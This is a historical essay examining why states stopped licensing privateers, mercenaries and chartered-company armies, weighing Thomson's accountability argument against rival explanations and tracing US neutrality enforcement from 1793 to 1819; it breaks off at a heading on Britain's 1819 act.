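# Why states stopped licensing private violence: accountability, entanglement and rival explanations

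## Privateers, mercenaries and company armies, and what ended

From the thirteenth century to the nineteenth, European rulers authorized private people to fight abroad. Shipowners armed their ships and hunted enemy merchant ships under government commissions. Soldiers hired themselves out to foreign kings, or their own princes rented them out by the regiment. Trading companies in Asia and North America kept armies and fought their own wars. By 1900 nearly all of this had stopped, and states used their own armies and navies when they wanted to use force overseas.

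In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson called these practices "authorized nonstate violence", meaning licensed private violence. She argued that states gave up the practices because other states began to hold them responsible for what their people did abroad. Rival explanations include richer treasuries, professional navies, growing trade and nationalism. Governments now considering taking control of AI capabilities from private companies face a related choice, and their motives may be just as mixed.

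### Privateers

A privateer was a privately owned armed ship that a state commissioned in wartime to capture enemy shipping for a share of the proceeds. The commissioning document, the letter of marque, was originally for peacetime use. It allowed a medieval merchant whom foreigners had robbed at sea to seize goods of equal value from any ship of the robber's nation. People soon confused this practice with wartime privateering, and the letter of marque became a general licence to raid. Henry III of England issued the first privateering commissions in 1243 and kept half the takings (Thomson, p. 22).

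A privateering cruise was a business venture. Hillmann and Gathmann (2010), in *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering*, collected records of 2,483 British cruises between 1689 and 1815 and describe partnerships of merchants who split the costs in fixed shares. In 1746, twelve owners paid about £1,887 to fit out the *Southwell* of Bristol for a four-month cruise with 24 guns and 200 men. Crews on specialised raiders like this one usually earned no wages, only a share of what they captured. Other commissioned ships were ordinary armed traders, whose owners wanted a letter of marque so that they could legally keep any prize they happened to meet.

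The licence came with conditions. Tabarrok and Nowrasteh (2015) describe the American rules of 1812 in *Privateers! Their History and Future*. Before sailing, the owners posted a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a crew of 150 or more, and forfeited it if the ship broke the rules. This was a serious sum, since fitting out a typical privateer cost about $25,000. After a capture, a few of the privateer's men sailed the prize to a friendly port and left the cargo untouched until a prize court, which judged captures at sea, had ruled. The judges relied on the ship's papers and questioned the captured officers and crew. If the vessel was enemy property, they ordered an auction. If the privateer had taken it without just cause, they could make the privateer's owners pay damages. American judges threw out the first two captures of that war because the captured captains had had no chance to learn that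 it had begun.

This paperwork distinguished a privateer from a pirate, who attacked without state authority. Courts treated pirates as criminals, but a captured privateersman had the same rights as a captured naval sailor. The system did not always control privateers at sea. During the Seven Years' War, some British privateers seized ships that Britain's own prize courts had just released (Thomson, p. 70).

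### Mercenaries and leased regiments

A mercenary is a soldier or sailor who fights for a foreign state or cause, usually for pay. Thomson ignores motives because nobody can observe them reliably, and uses the word for enlisting in, or recruiting for, a foreign army (p. 27).

Rulers first turned to hired soldiers because feudal armies were poorly suited to attack. A knight owed about forty days' service a year and had no duty to serve abroad. In the twelfth century the English king began to let men pay cash instead of serving, and he could use the money to hire soldiers anywhere.

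By the eighteenth century, rulers had two main ways to get foreign troops. They could recruit foreigners individually into their regular regiments, as Frederick the Great of Prussia did in places as distant as Italy, or lease whole regiments from another ruler. A German prince first leased out troops in this way in the 1660s, to Venice, and several small German states came to live off the income. Dutch, English and Venetian subsidies funded the army of Hesse-Cassel for almost forty years before Britain took it over completely in 1727. A later ruler of Hesse-Cassel called these troops "our Peru", after the source of Spain's silver.

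Thomson puts the foreign share of a typical eighteenth-century army at 20 to 30 percent (p. 95). Her own figures for Prussia, Britain, France and Spain range from 14 percent for Spain in 1799 to 66 percent for Prussia in 1743, and eight of the thirteen are above 30 percent (p. 29). Her summary figure is usually too low, at least for Prussia and Britain.

### Chartered companies

A chartered company was a trading company to which a state gave governing powers, often including the right to raise troops and make war. Its charter usually also granted a monopoly of trade with a distant region. The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter allowed it to sign treaties, build forts, enlist soldiers and wage defensive war. The English East India Company's 1661 charter allowed it to make war or peace with any non-Christian ruler. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in what is now Canada, got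 similar terms in 1670, but it needed the king's permission to fight another Christian monarch (pp. 35–36, 103).

The companies used these powers very differently. The English East India Company employed about 9,000 Indian soldiers in 1765 and 100,000 by 1782 (p. 38). The Hudson's Bay Company manned one of its forts with tailors, masons and blacksmiths (p. 39). The companies also differed in how private they were. Dutch merchants largely ran theirs, while the French and Portuguese companies were effectively state enterprises (p. 33).

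### Why rulers liked private force

The most obvious attraction was cost. A navy needs money in peacetime as well as in war, and early modern governments were bad at collecting taxes. Privateers let them add warships at the owners' expense. The historian Faye Kert, writing on the War of 1812, describes privateering as a way to annoy the enemy "at little or no cost to the government". That slightly overstates the benefit, since privateers also competed with the navy for skilled seamen, as Hillmann and Gathmann point out. Companies could also become expensive, and the Dutch government had to subsidise its West India Company from 1631 (Thomson, p. 66). Leased regiments always cost money, but they gave the hirer men he could not easily raise at home.

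Private force could also be quick. When the United States declared war on Britain on June 18, 1812, its navy had eight seaworthy ships. Investors in Baltimore had expected the war. Their privateer, the *Comet*, received its commission eleven days after the declaration and took its first prize on July 26, according to Tabarrok and Nowrasteh.

Private ventures also gave states deniability, the ability to profit from a private act while credibly disclaiming responsibility for it. Thomson emphasizes this (pp. 21, 43). Her best evidence is the advice James I of England received about planting a colony in Virginia, on land that Spain claimed. If the venture failed, his advisers told him, "It is but the attempt of private gentlemen, the State suffers noe losse". If it succeeded, he could claim the results.

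Rulers could deny responsibility for colonising companies much more easily than for privateers. A privateer carried a commission, which foreign courts recognised, to prove that a government backed the ship. A king who had leased regiments from another ruler could hardly disown them either. But rulers could disown raiders who had only a hint of approval. Sir Walter Raleigh kept attacking Spanish America after England had made peace with Spain, assuming that the Crown would ignore it, but the Crown executed him in 1618 (p. 23).

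### Who decides, who allocates, who owns

Common definitions of the state refer to its "control" of violence, and Thomson's complaint is that the word covers several different things (pp. 7–9). A government can direct ships that it does not own. It can also own soldiers and rent them out. So she asks three questions about any armed force:

- Who decides on its use?
- Does it go where an authority sends it, or where the market does?
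- Who owns it, counting the men as well as the weapons and money?

Her own table pairs the question about decisions with only one of the others at a time, and it leaves the companies out. Filling the gaps from her descriptions of each practice gives roughly this:

| Force | Who decides on its use | Authority or market | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern standing army | The state | Authority | The state |
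| Leased regiment | States: the lender consents, the hirer directs | Market | The lending state |
| Privateer | The state, through the commission | Market: owners sail for profit | Private owners |
| Chartered company's army | Largely the company, within its charter | Market: the company serves its trade | The company |
| Pirate ship | The pirates | Market: they sail for plunder | The pirates |

The chartered company is the unusual case. A privateer joined a war that his government was already fighting, whereas a company with a charter like the English East India Company's of 1661 could start a war itself. Apart from having a charter, the company resembles the pirate on all three questions.

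According to Thomson, by 1900 states decided on the use of force, owned it and allocated it by authority. These changes could happen separately. From 1784, a government board supervised the English East India Company's military affairs while the company kept its army, so the state had gained much of the power to decide on the use of force without owning it.

### Disuse, delegitimation and suppression

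The claim that states "abolished" private violence in the nineteenth century conflates changes that came at different times and perhaps for different reasons.

Disuse occurs when a practice stops but states keep the right to permit it. Delegitimation occurs when a practice loses its standing as something states may properly permit, for example through a treaty. Suppression concerns violence that no state has licensed. Navies and courts suppressed pirates, and the United States tried to suppress "filibusters", private adventurers who led armed expeditions against countries with which it was at peace.

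Privateering shows that a practice can fall into disuse long before it is delegitimated. Britain and France issued no letters of marque after the Napoleonic Wars, which ended in 1815. They issued none in the Crimean War either, but they kept the right to do so. US President Franklin Pierce sent their diplomatic notes to Congress in May 1854, in *Rights Accorded to Neutrals and Rights Claimed by Belligerents*. The two governments had resolved "for the present" not to authorize letters of marque, and Queen Victoria declared that issuing them was not her "present intention". They renounced the right only in 1856, in the Declaration of Paris, which *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014) presents as an aggressive British move against America's main weapon in a war with Britain.

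The forty years before 1856 are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because neither country fought a major naval power between 1815 and 1854. The Crimean War was the only serious test. Hillmann and Gathmann place the decline of British privateering earlier, in the wars of 1793 to 1815, and link it largely to merchants' growing opportunities in ordinary trade. If they are right, British shipowners were losing interest in privateering decades before their government renounced it.

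The gap between abandoning privateering and formally renouncing it was even longer in the United States. The federal government commissioned no privateers in the Civil War or in the war with Spain in 1898. Congress did not approve an international agreement renouncing the practice until 1961, and then only by implication, as the historian Michael J. Crawford notes.

Britain restricted its subjects' service in foreign armies in 1819, but it still hired 16,500 Germans, Italians and Swiss for its own army in 1854 (Thomson, p. 88). No one formally banned chartered companies with armies (p. 105). Instead, individual companies went bankrupt, lost their powers to the state or became ordinary businesses.

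States began suppressing piracy before they gave up privateering, although the blurred line between pirate and privateer made suppression harder. Thomson argues that while states insisted on using private raiders, piracy "could not even be defined, much less suppressed" (p. 140). This is hard to reconcile with her own chronology, in which authorities were hanging pirates en masse by the early eighteenth century (p. 108), at a time when an English act of 1708 was paying privateers a bounty for prisoners (p. 23). Her argument fits the corsairs of North Africa better, because their rulers claimed to have commissioned them. But France ended that raiding by conquering Algiers in 1830 (pp. 111–112), a generation before the Declaration of Paris.

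The main legal dates, with Thomson's pages, are these:

- 1794: The US Neutrality Act barred people in the United States from enlisting for a foreign state, and from launching military expeditions against countries at peace with it (p. 78).
- 1819: Britain forbade its natural-born subjects to enlist in any foreign army (pp. 81, 85).
- 1856: Seven powers, Britain and France among them, gave up privateering in the Declaration of Paris (pp. 70–71).
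- 1858: After the revolt in India, Britain transferred the East India Company's territories and governing powers to the Crown (p. 102).
- 1870: Britain extended its enlistment ban to all British subjects, but limited it to foreign states at war with a country at peace with Britain (p. 81). In the same year the Hudson's Bay Company surrendered its rights of government (pp. 104–105).

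## The argument from accountability and entanglement

Licensing private violence could cause a ruler several kinds of trouble. Thomson argues that states gave it up mostly because of trouble with other governments, but much of her evidence concerns other kinds, so it helps to separate them first.

### Loss of control, accountability and entanglement

Loss of control means that a licensee does something its own government does not want, whether or not a foreign state is involved. In 1741 George II approved a naval expedition to look for the Northwest Passage, and the navy pressed the Hudson's Bay Company into agreeing to house the crews over the winter. When the two ships arrived, the company's agent at the fort fired a volley across their bows. The commander eventually negotiated shelter for his men in a company building (p. 66). The incident was embarrassing, but Britain did not owe another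 state an apology.

Accountability begins when another state makes a government answer, by payment, apology or war, for what private people did. In the mid-eighteenth century a British privateer attacked a Prussian subject's ship. Frederick the Great responded by seizing the money he owed English lenders on the Silesian loan and using the interest to compensate the injured merchants (p. 70). A government could face such a demand even if the privateer had done exactly what that government wanted.

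Entanglement means that private people draw their state into a conflict, whether the state licensed them or merely failed to restrain them. The Dutch West India Company took part of Brazil from Portugal and then struggled to hold it. The Dutch and the Portuguese agreed a truce in Europe in 1641, but Portuguese settlers in Brazil revolted against the company. The Dutch government had to send a relief expedition, which saved Recife in 1646. From then on, the company depended completely on the state's forces (pp. 62, 66). The state was rescuing a company it had licensed, not answering to Portugal for what the company had done.

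Thomson's main concern about entanglement is the risk that a state at war would treat a neutral as an enemy because the neutral's citizens were fighting for the other side (p. 59). American leaders worried about this in 1793, when a French diplomat was recruiting Americans to attack British ships (p. 77).

Short summaries of Thomson's book tend to lose these distinctions. *A Few More Sovereignties*, an online review, says roughly that states benefited from private violence but got rid of it because it had unintended consequences, such as privateers turning pirate. That is an argument from loss of control, and it leaves out the foreign governments that are central to her own version.

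### Thomson's argument in steps

Thomson spreads the argument across her book. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Rulers licensed private violence because it gave them power cheaply and let them deny responsibility when it went wrong (pp. 20–21, 43).
2. The people they licensed exceeded their orders, pursued their own ends and sometimes became pirates (pp. 43, 54, 67–68).
3. Other states began to hold the home state responsible (pp. 19, 59).
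4. Disowning the culprits stopped working. A state could not claim a monopoly of force within its territory and also refuse to answer for force that came out of it (pp. 4, 149).
5. States therefore took violence into their own hands or made it a crime (p. 149).

States ended up accepting responsibility for any violence that came from their territory. Thomson points out that responsibility could have followed nationality instead (p. 147). England would then have answered for English subjects wherever they fought, but not for foreigners who launched an attack from English soil. The Mughal emperor of India applied something like the nationality rule in the 1690s. After an English pirate captured one of his ships, he retaliated against the East India Company, which had not robbed him but whose people were English and within his reach. He seized company property, imprisoned fifty of its employees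 and declared that Europeans trading with India would be responsible for the safety of his shipping (pp. 48–49).

In Thomson's account, the pressure for change came from other rulers, while people at home mostly resisted it (pp. 4, 19). Nobody planned the overall result, because governments dealt with one practice at a time as each caused a diplomatic problem (pp. 20, 69). Rulers wanted power and wealth throughout, but their knowledge of the side effects changed (p. 20). Thomson also denies that military strength decided the matter, since weak states as well as strong ones set the new standards (p. 20).

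### Cheap, deniable and hard to control

There is good evidence that private force was often cheap, with the exceptions already noted. The other half of the argument's first step, deniability, is weaker. Thomson dates the invention of deniability to the early seventeenth century (p. 43), but by then English kings had been commissioning privateers for more than 350 years. Deniability therefore can't explain how the licensing system began, though it may help to explain the colonising companies of the 1600s.

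Plenty of evidence shows that licensees exceeded their orders. In 1622 the English East India Company joined Persia in driving the Portuguese from Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, although England and Portugal were at peace. More than a thousand men died on the attackers' side alone. The English government then had to decide whether the company had committed piracy. The company paid the king and the lord high admiral £10,000 each, as their share of the prizes, and received control of the Persian trade (pp. 61, 63).

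The king hardly seems a victim here. Thomson similarly argues that rulers in general wanted "maximum freedom with minimum responsibility", and she thinks this desire caused more of the trouble than their inability to supervise people on the other side of the world (p. 43).

She also describes a trade-off in the licences. Strict rules reduced the profits that drew private people into war, while loose rules let them do as they pleased (p. 43). Henry VIII's experience fits this. English privateers had to share their prizes with many officials, and their contribution to the country's naval strength had declined. In 1544 Henry let them keep everything they captured (p. 23).

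France is a counterexample. In 1681 it began requiring privateers to post a bond of 15,000 livres and carry at least six guns. French privateering still peaked between 1689 and 1697, when war had disrupted the ports' ordinary trade and left merchants with little else to invest in (p. 24). So the trade-off probably existed, but it did not always make regulated privateering unattractive.

The claim that privateering bred pirates is more doubtful. Thomson describes a cycle in which a government commissioned privateers in wartime, left them unemployed when peace came, chased them half-heartedly when they turned pirate, and pardoned them when it needed privateers again (p. 54). She writes that thousands of men with up to ten years' experience of raiding turned to piracy after the War of the Spanish Succession ended in 1713 (p. 49). Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy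 of Private Violence*, draws on the historian Marcus Rediker to argue that most pirates after 1713 had come from merchant ships, and that the main causes were falling wages, a slump in shipping and harsher discipline. The two accounts overlap, since the same sailors moved between merchant ships, privateers and the navy. But if Mabee is right about the causes, the peace would probably have produced a wave of piracy even without a large privateering fleet.

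Pirates also needed buyers for their plunder. Some tried to set up again in Madagascar in 1718 and 1719, but the American dealers and corrupt colonial officials who had handled it twenty years earlier were gone (p. 53). Thomson considers the great age of piracy over by 1730 (p. 54). British privateering continued until 1815, so states probably didn't turn against privateers because some became pirates.

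### Holding rulers responsible was an old practice

Thomson's own cases contradict her claim that the question of a state's accountability for its citizens' acts abroad "did not arise before the late-eighteenth century" (p. 147). The Mughal emperor raised the question in the 1690s. In 1682 a French expedition attacked a Hudson's Bay Company post in peacetime, and after an outcry in England the French king had to disown the attack and promise the company satisfaction (p. 61). Even the medieval letter of marque rested on a crude form of accountability, in which every member of a group answered for the wrongs of the others (p. 22).

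Accountability did not grow steadily either, since disowning a raider worked better for England in the 1670s than it had half a century earlier. Raleigh was beheaded in 1618 after Spain protested about his raids. In 1670 England signed a treaty with Spain promising to restrain attacks on Spanish possessions. Henry Morgan, who operated from English Jamaica, then attacked Panama. England arrested the governor of Jamaica and called Morgan home to answer for the attack, but punished neither man. The governor went back as chief justice, and Morgan was knighted and became lieutenant-governor (p. 47).

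Some injured rulers got their way because they held something the other side valued. The Mughal emperor had the company's goods and staff, and Frederick had the English lenders' money. In 1618 Spain's leverage was probably James I's wish to keep the peace. Accountability in these cases seems to have come more from bargaining power than from a new principle of sovereignty.

The claim that disowning "stopped working" also needs narrowing. Disowning had never worked well for commissioned privateers, and it continued to work after the period in which it supposedly failed. Thomson writes that nineteenth-century American leaders gave filibusters tacit approval, which left them free to disavow failure or exploit success (p. 142). She argues that modern leaders can still use private violence but have to hide their part in it, because calling it a purely private venture no longer clears them of responsibility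 (p. 153). It is more defensible to claim, as she does, that deniability became harder to achieve but remained possible.

### Why it took centuries

If rulers gave up private violence because they learned about the problems it caused them, they learned very slowly. Thomson herself says that the problems with privateering "became evident early on" (p. 69). Yet in 1744, after a century of complaints, raids and pardons, George II pardoned all criminals who would serve as privateers (p. 23).

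One possible reason is that the benefits came during a war, when the government badly needed ships, while many of the problems came afterwards. A king could know that his privateers would cause trouble later and still commission them. In that case, something other than more knowledge must have changed his decision.

The claim that rulers' preferences stayed the same is also difficult to test, because a king's motives are not much easier to observe than a mercenary's. A ruler who has learned about an old danger and a ruler who faces a new one will both become more cautious. Telling them apart would require letters or cabinet papers in which officials explain what changed their minds.

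Thomson answers the question of timing more directly in her conclusion (pp. 147–149), where she gives two reasons. First, the rise of republican government made it harder for a state to disclaim what its citizens did. Second, states had long claimed to own stretches of ocean but had dropped nearly all of these claims by about 1800 (pp. 108–109). Once nobody was sovereign over the high seas, governments needed some other rule about who answered for violence there.

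This may help explain how states dealt with pirates and privateers. It does much less to explain why they restricted foreign enlistment or took over the companies' armies, since most of those soldiers fought on land. Frederick also did not need a settled theory of the high seas to take the English lenders' money.

### Why ban it when they could regulate it?

Even if other states did make licensing more dangerous, a government could have responded by supervising its licensees more closely. Thomson writes in her conclusion that "regulation failed" (p. 145), but earlier she says of privateering in the 1850s that "expanding state regulation and control was a viable option" (p. 75).

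Her evidence on the Seven Years' War supports the earlier statement. By 1758 British privateers were out of control, and English insurance companies protested as their losses mounted. The government set a minimum size for privateering ships and made their owners post proper security. This got rid of the small fishing boats turned privateers, whose crews had behaved worst, and improved the conduct of crews on the larger vessels. Britain also restored captured ships to their owners and offered pay to privateers who accepted naval discipline. With great effort, it pacified the neutral states whose trade had suffered (p. 70).

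So foreign complaints could produce regulation without a ban. According to Thomson, protests by friendly states, neutrals and insurers led only to tighter controls, and privateering ended for good when Britain, the greatest commercial and naval power, came to see it as a problem (p. 70). This is hard to reconcile with her claim that military strength did not decide the outcome. It also fits poorly with the argument from accountability, because Britain in 1856 was mainly worried about what other countries' privateers could do to British trade (pp. 72–73) rather than about having to answer for its own people.

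The English insurers are a problem for Thomson's claim that the pressure came from other rulers. So are the free traders, who attacked the chartered companies' monopolies from the beginning (p. 99), and the American colonists, who began to turn against pirates in 1699, when the pirates started seizing colonial tobacco (p. 50). Thomson could still be right in a weaker sense. Domestic critics opposed the companies for two centuries before the state claimed formal sovereignty over company territory (p. 143), so their objections were evidently not enough. Foreign relations may have given governments a reason to do what some of their subjects had long wanted.

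The claim that nobody planned the result holds up better, provided that "the result" means the end of private violence in general. The governments that banned privateering "knew precisely what they wanted to achieve" (p. 75), but they apparently had no plan for that broader outcome.

### One outcome, several linked cases

Thomson concedes that the end of private violence is a single case and that the practices within it are not wholly independent of each other (p. 5). This limits how much her comparison can prove about causes.

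Her account of the process makes the difficulty worse. She calls it a sequence of "largely unrelated" actions (p. 145) and says that each practice ended in its own circumstances (p. 6), but she also describes an "upward spiral" in which control over one kind of violence led to control over others (p. 146). These descriptions partly conflict. If the actions were unrelated, each practice offers a fairly independent test, but the practices may have ended for different reasons. If there was a spiral, perhaps only the first step required foreign pressure, and the later ones add little evidence that such pressure was the cause.

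A study that covers only practices that ended also can't show how often foreign complaints failed to end one. Privateering before 1815 provides some of that evidence, since complaints about it failed for centuries. Several chartered companies, by contrast, ran out of money (p. 97), so they would have disappeared whether or not any foreign government objected.

It is still possible to trace a single decision and check whether a foreign demand came first. In the case of the Mughal emperor's reprisals, it did. The company appealed to London, which initially refused to send the navy. When the company tried escorting the emperor's ships itself, the pirates began attacking company ships, which they had previously left alone. London sent four warships to Madagascar in 1699 (pp. 48–49). Thomson concludes that by pressuring the company, the emperor had made piracy a problem for the British state (pp.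 109–110). But the case shows only that foreign pressure could make a state suppress piracy, which it had not authorized. That is easier than making a state give up violence it found useful.

### Were "state" and "private" separate things yet?

Mabee objects to Thomson's categories, arguing that "state", "private" and "market", as modern readers understand them, did not yet exist as separate spheres in early modern Europe. Kings treated their countries almost as family estates, and merchants with royal monopolies were closely tied to the political elite. A distinct private economy emerged only with industrial capitalism. Thomson asks whether authority or the market sent a given force into action, and Mabee's answer for a privateer is both. He also argues that violent private organisations were part of the state's power and did not come to challenge its sovereignty. In his view, states dropped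 them when they became less useful.

Considerable evidence supports him. The French crown lent royal warships to private raiding ventures. Elizabeth I invested in a voyage by Francis Drake that repaid its backers 47 times over (Thomson, p. 23). A Dutch pamphlet of 1622 complained that shareholders with a grievance against the East India Company could go to the magistrates, the admiralties or the national assembly, but would find the company's directors sitting in each (p. 100).

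If Mabee is right, deniability was largely a fiction, because the "private" party was often the ruler's business partner. The usual story that states gradually took violence back from private hands would also be wrong about the starting point.

Thomson says repeatedly that the lines between state and private, and between politics and economics, were blurred or did not exist (pp. 19, 41). In her view, the end of private violence helped to draw them. This answers the charge that she overlooked the problem, but her classification table still separates the categories more neatly than her history does.

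People at the time also used the distinction. James I's advisers relied on it when advising him about Virginia. In 1644 the directors of the Dutch East India Company told their government that the places they had captured in Asia were the property of private merchants, not national conquests, and that the merchants could sell them to anyone, even the king of Spain (p. 62). The directors had an obvious interest in saying so, but they could hardly have made the argument to an audience that did not understand the difference. The Hudson's Bay Company also fired on the Royal Navy, and it would be odd to describe it as simply part of the state's power while it was doing so.

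Mabee concentrates on the years from about 1650 to 1750 and finds that the line between privateers and pirates was already hardening by 1700. The main legal changes came between 1794 and 1870, so his objection weakens the early steps of Thomson's argument more than the later ones. Accountability also requires only a foreign ruler with a grievance and a government to which he can take it, not a fully separate private sphere.

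Mabee's rival explanation is a more serious challenge. He attributes the decline of private violence to navies that could protect merchant ships, the growing value of trade compared with plunder, and changes in naval warfare. Thomson did not set out to test such an explanation. As Mabee points out, she says in a note that her book addresses the development of a global capitalist economy "at best, only indirectly" (p. 199).

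### Two causes, one outcome

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows why that omission matters. Suppose that a government licenses private force only when

V − K > q × r × C

Here V is the value of the private force over the state's own best alternative, and K is the cost of supervising it. The chance of a serious incident is q, the chance that another state holds the government responsible for such an incident is r, and the cost of being held responsible is C. Deniability keeps r low. Loss of control raises q, and any damage that licensees do to their own state reduces V.

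In every row below, C is 1,000.

| Situation | V | K | q | r | V − K | q × r × C | Does licensing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 90 | 60 | Yes |
| Other states hold the government responsible more often | 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 90 | 150 | No |
| Private force becomes less useful | 50 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40 | 60 | No |
| A little of both | 80 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 70 | 75 | No |
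| More accountability, but closer supervision | 100 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | Yes |

Thomson's argument is about a rise in r, and Mabee's is about a fall in V, which could happen because the state now has a navy that does the job better. Either change, if large enough, would make a government stop licensing, so the fact that it stopped doesn't show which one happened. Two smaller changes may also combine to make it stop when neither would be sufficient alone. With these numbers, licensing would still be worthwhile if only V fell to 80 or only r rose to 0.25.

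The last row shows the case for regulation. Spending 30 more on supervision cuts the chance of an incident from 0.3 to 0.1, which makes licensing worthwhile again despite the greater risk of blame. Thomson's trade-off between control and profit would weaken this case if the stricter rules also drove away the best privateers. If V fell from 100 to 80, the government would be weighing 40 against 50 and would do better to stop licensing. Whether a state should regulate or ban privateering therefore depends on how much supervision improves privateers' behaviour and how much it reduces their usefulness.

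Separating the two causes requires looking at when states acted, which states acted first and what they did. If accountability was the main cause, states should have imposed new controls soon after incidents and foreign complaints, while people were still using the practice heavily. Fear of blame should also have led weak states to act early, because they had the most to lose from a stronger state's anger. If private force had lost its value, the practice should have faded before anyone banned it, starting in the states with the best navies and the most money.

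How states stopped licensing private violence also helps show why they stopped. A government that fears blame has reason to punish unlicensed violence from its territory and compensate the victims, since foreign rulers may not care whether the culprits had a licence. If a government has stopped licensing only because it no longer needs private force, it can let its licences lapse quietly or trade away the right to issue them for something it wants more.

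On these tests, falling value seems to explain the end of British privateering better than accountability does, since the practice stopped four decades before Britain renounced it. The American law of 1794 looks more like a result of accountability, since a weak state passed it soon after British protests. But some developments, such as growing trade, could have worked through both causes. Trade made peaceful business more attractive than plunder, which lowered V. It also put more ships, goods and loans within reach of an angry foreign ruler, which would have raised both r and C.

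## Neutral governments and citizens who fought foreign wars

A privateer could draw his own country towards war even if another country had licensed him, because neutrality worked only as long as the countries at war accepted it. They judged a neutral by what other neutrals usually did, and Thomson argues that a country that fell short of that standard could end up in the war (p. 84).

Hansard's *Foreign Enlistment Bill* records a House of Commons debate of 1823 in which one speaker said that Britain, when at war, had always claimed the right to attack a neutral that assisted its enemy. It was less clear whether a private citizen's help counted as his country's help. In the same debate, Alexander Baring pointed out that Britons had served foreign rulers for centuries without dragging Britain into war. British seamen had done much of Catherine the Great's fighting against Sweden, and a proclamation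 brought them home when Britain and Russia came close to war. If Baring was right, foreign service risked war only when other states chose to object to it.

### French privateers in American ports

President George Washington proclaimed American neutrality in the war between Britain and France on April 22, 1793. Two weeks earlier, the new French minister, Edmond-Charles Genet, had landed at Charleston, South Carolina, with 300 blank commissions. He used four of them to turn American ships into French privateers, according to *Navigating Neutrality* (Moats, 2021). The French navy could not match the British navy, and American ships and sailors were a convenient substitute.

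Genet relied on a treaty of 1778 that allowed French privateers to bring their prizes into American ports and forbade France's enemies to fit out privateers there. He inferred that France itself could fit out privateers in those ports. Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, replied that the treaty gave no such permission. He added that a foreign power infringed American sovereignty by issuing military commissions on American soil, particularly to American citizens (Thomson, p. 77).

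The British minister, George Hammond, sent his first protest on May 2, after a French warship had seized a British merchant ship in Delaware Bay. The Americans decided that the bay was their territory, and Genet returned the ship. Captures on the open sea were harder to settle, and at first Washington treated them as a matter between Britain and France, even if the privateer came from an American port. On June 5 his government ordered the privateers to leave, but it had no navy to enforce the order.

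In July the French were arming a captured British ship, the *Little Sarah*, with fourteen guns at Philadelphia, then the capital. Cabinet members Alexander Hamilton and Henry Knox wanted to place guns on an island downriver to stop her. Jefferson objected that this could start the hostilities they were trying to avoid. Washington asked the French to hold the ship while he sought the Supreme Court's advice, but Genet sent her to sea. The government risked war with Britain if it let the privateers sail and war with France if it fired on them.

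On August 3 the cabinet went further and decided that the United States must restore, or pay for, any prizes taken since June 5 by privateers from its ports, and that France should reimburse it. Jefferson's letter to George Hammond of September 5 named three British ships that the Americans would pay for if they could not get them back. For captures after August 7 the government promised only to return what it could, since by then it was enforcing its rules (Thomson, p. 78). It therefore accepted liability only for the weeks when it had failed to act.

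Treaties with three of the warring nations required the United States to protect their ships. It had no such treaty with Britain, but Washington decided to protect British ships in the same way. The two governments later annexed Jefferson's letter to the Jay Treaty of 1794, which settled several of their disputes.

### An acquittal and a statute

Gideon Henfield, an American sailor, had joined one of Genet's privateers on the promise that he would command its first prize. When he brought that prize into Philadelphia in May, the authorities arrested him. Ingram (2018) summarises one argument in the case as being that Henfield had committed an act of war against Britain, and that Britain would have cause to declare war if the United States did nothing. Justice James Wilson told the jurors that the interests of four million fellow citizens might depend on their verdict, according to the report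 of *Henfield's Case*.

The jury acquitted Henfield on July 29. Congress had never made his conduct a crime, and such a federal prosecution had no precedent, as the Federal Judicial Center explains in *Chief Justice John Jay, Henfield's Case (1793)*. Genet had paid for the defence. Newspapers praised the jury for upholding the right of free men to fight for liberty (Thomson, p. 87).

Congress passed the Neutrality Act the next year. It banned enlisting and recruiting for foreign states inside the United States, but citizens could still travel abroad and enlist there (pp. 78–79). A government that mainly wanted a monopoly on its citizens' military service would have had reason to ban enlistment abroad too. The act's focus on U.S. territory is what one would expect from a government that feared foreign complaints.

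The act also stopped private people from raising armies for their own purposes. Thomson reads this as the central government claiming the exclusive right to make war (pp. 79, 86–87). But the French were then trying to organise a private invasion of Spanish Louisiana, which would also have angered Spain, so this part of the act fits either motive.

The order of events supports fear of entanglement as the explanation. Washington proclaimed neutrality before Hammond's first protest, and Moats finds that nobody in his divided cabinet wanted to join the war. They disagreed about how to put neutrality into practice and which officials should enforce it. When Hamilton proposed that customs officers report violations to his own department, the Treasury, Jefferson complained that they would become spies on their fellow citizens and that the Treasury already had too much influence. Moats shows that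 enforcing neutrality did much to build the federal government. In 1793 this growth looks more like a result of the policy than the reason for it, although Henfield's acquittal probably made Washington want the extra authority too.

### Baltimore's war with Spain

The Neutrality Act soon faced a harder test in Baltimore, where trade was shrinking after the War of 1812 and many captains knew how to raid merchant ships. Spain's American colonies were in revolt and had no navies. In early 1816 Captain Thomas Taylor arrived with six letters of marque from Buenos Aires, and the rebels' representatives later signed more than a hundred blank ones (Hopkins, 2008, *For Freedom and Profit*).

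Hopkins thinks the privateers brought the United States to the brink of war with Spain. In 1817 Congress extended the neutrality laws, which had covered service for foreign princes and states, to service for colonies, districts and peoples (Thomson, p. 78). Congressman John Randolph said during the debate that the bill was really a peace treaty between Spain and Baltimore.

Captains found ways around neutrality laws. John Danels had a ship built in Baltimore and let another man take it out of port in April 1818. He came aboard from a pilot boat downriver, and the crew brought the cannon up from the hold on the way to the Atlantic. At Buenos Aires he sold the ship to the rebel government, became a citizen and bought it back, so neither he nor the ship was still American. In about six weeks he plundered or sank more than 26 Spanish and Portuguese vessels. He then returned to Baltimore, claiming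 his ship was about to sink, and deposited $488,000 in a local bank while he waited for repairs.

Baltimore's customs collector and a federal judge may have been silent partners in the groups that financed privateering voyages. The danger from Spain was enough to get a law through Congress, but not enough to make officials enforce it against popular and profitable privateers. This suggests that the government wanted to answer Spanish complaints without causing much trouble at home, and it is poor evidence that the government was determined to monopolise force. Pressure from the United States and European powers on the rebel governments may have done as much as the law to curb privateering. By late 1819 most of those governments had stopped issuing commissions.

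### Britain's act of 1819

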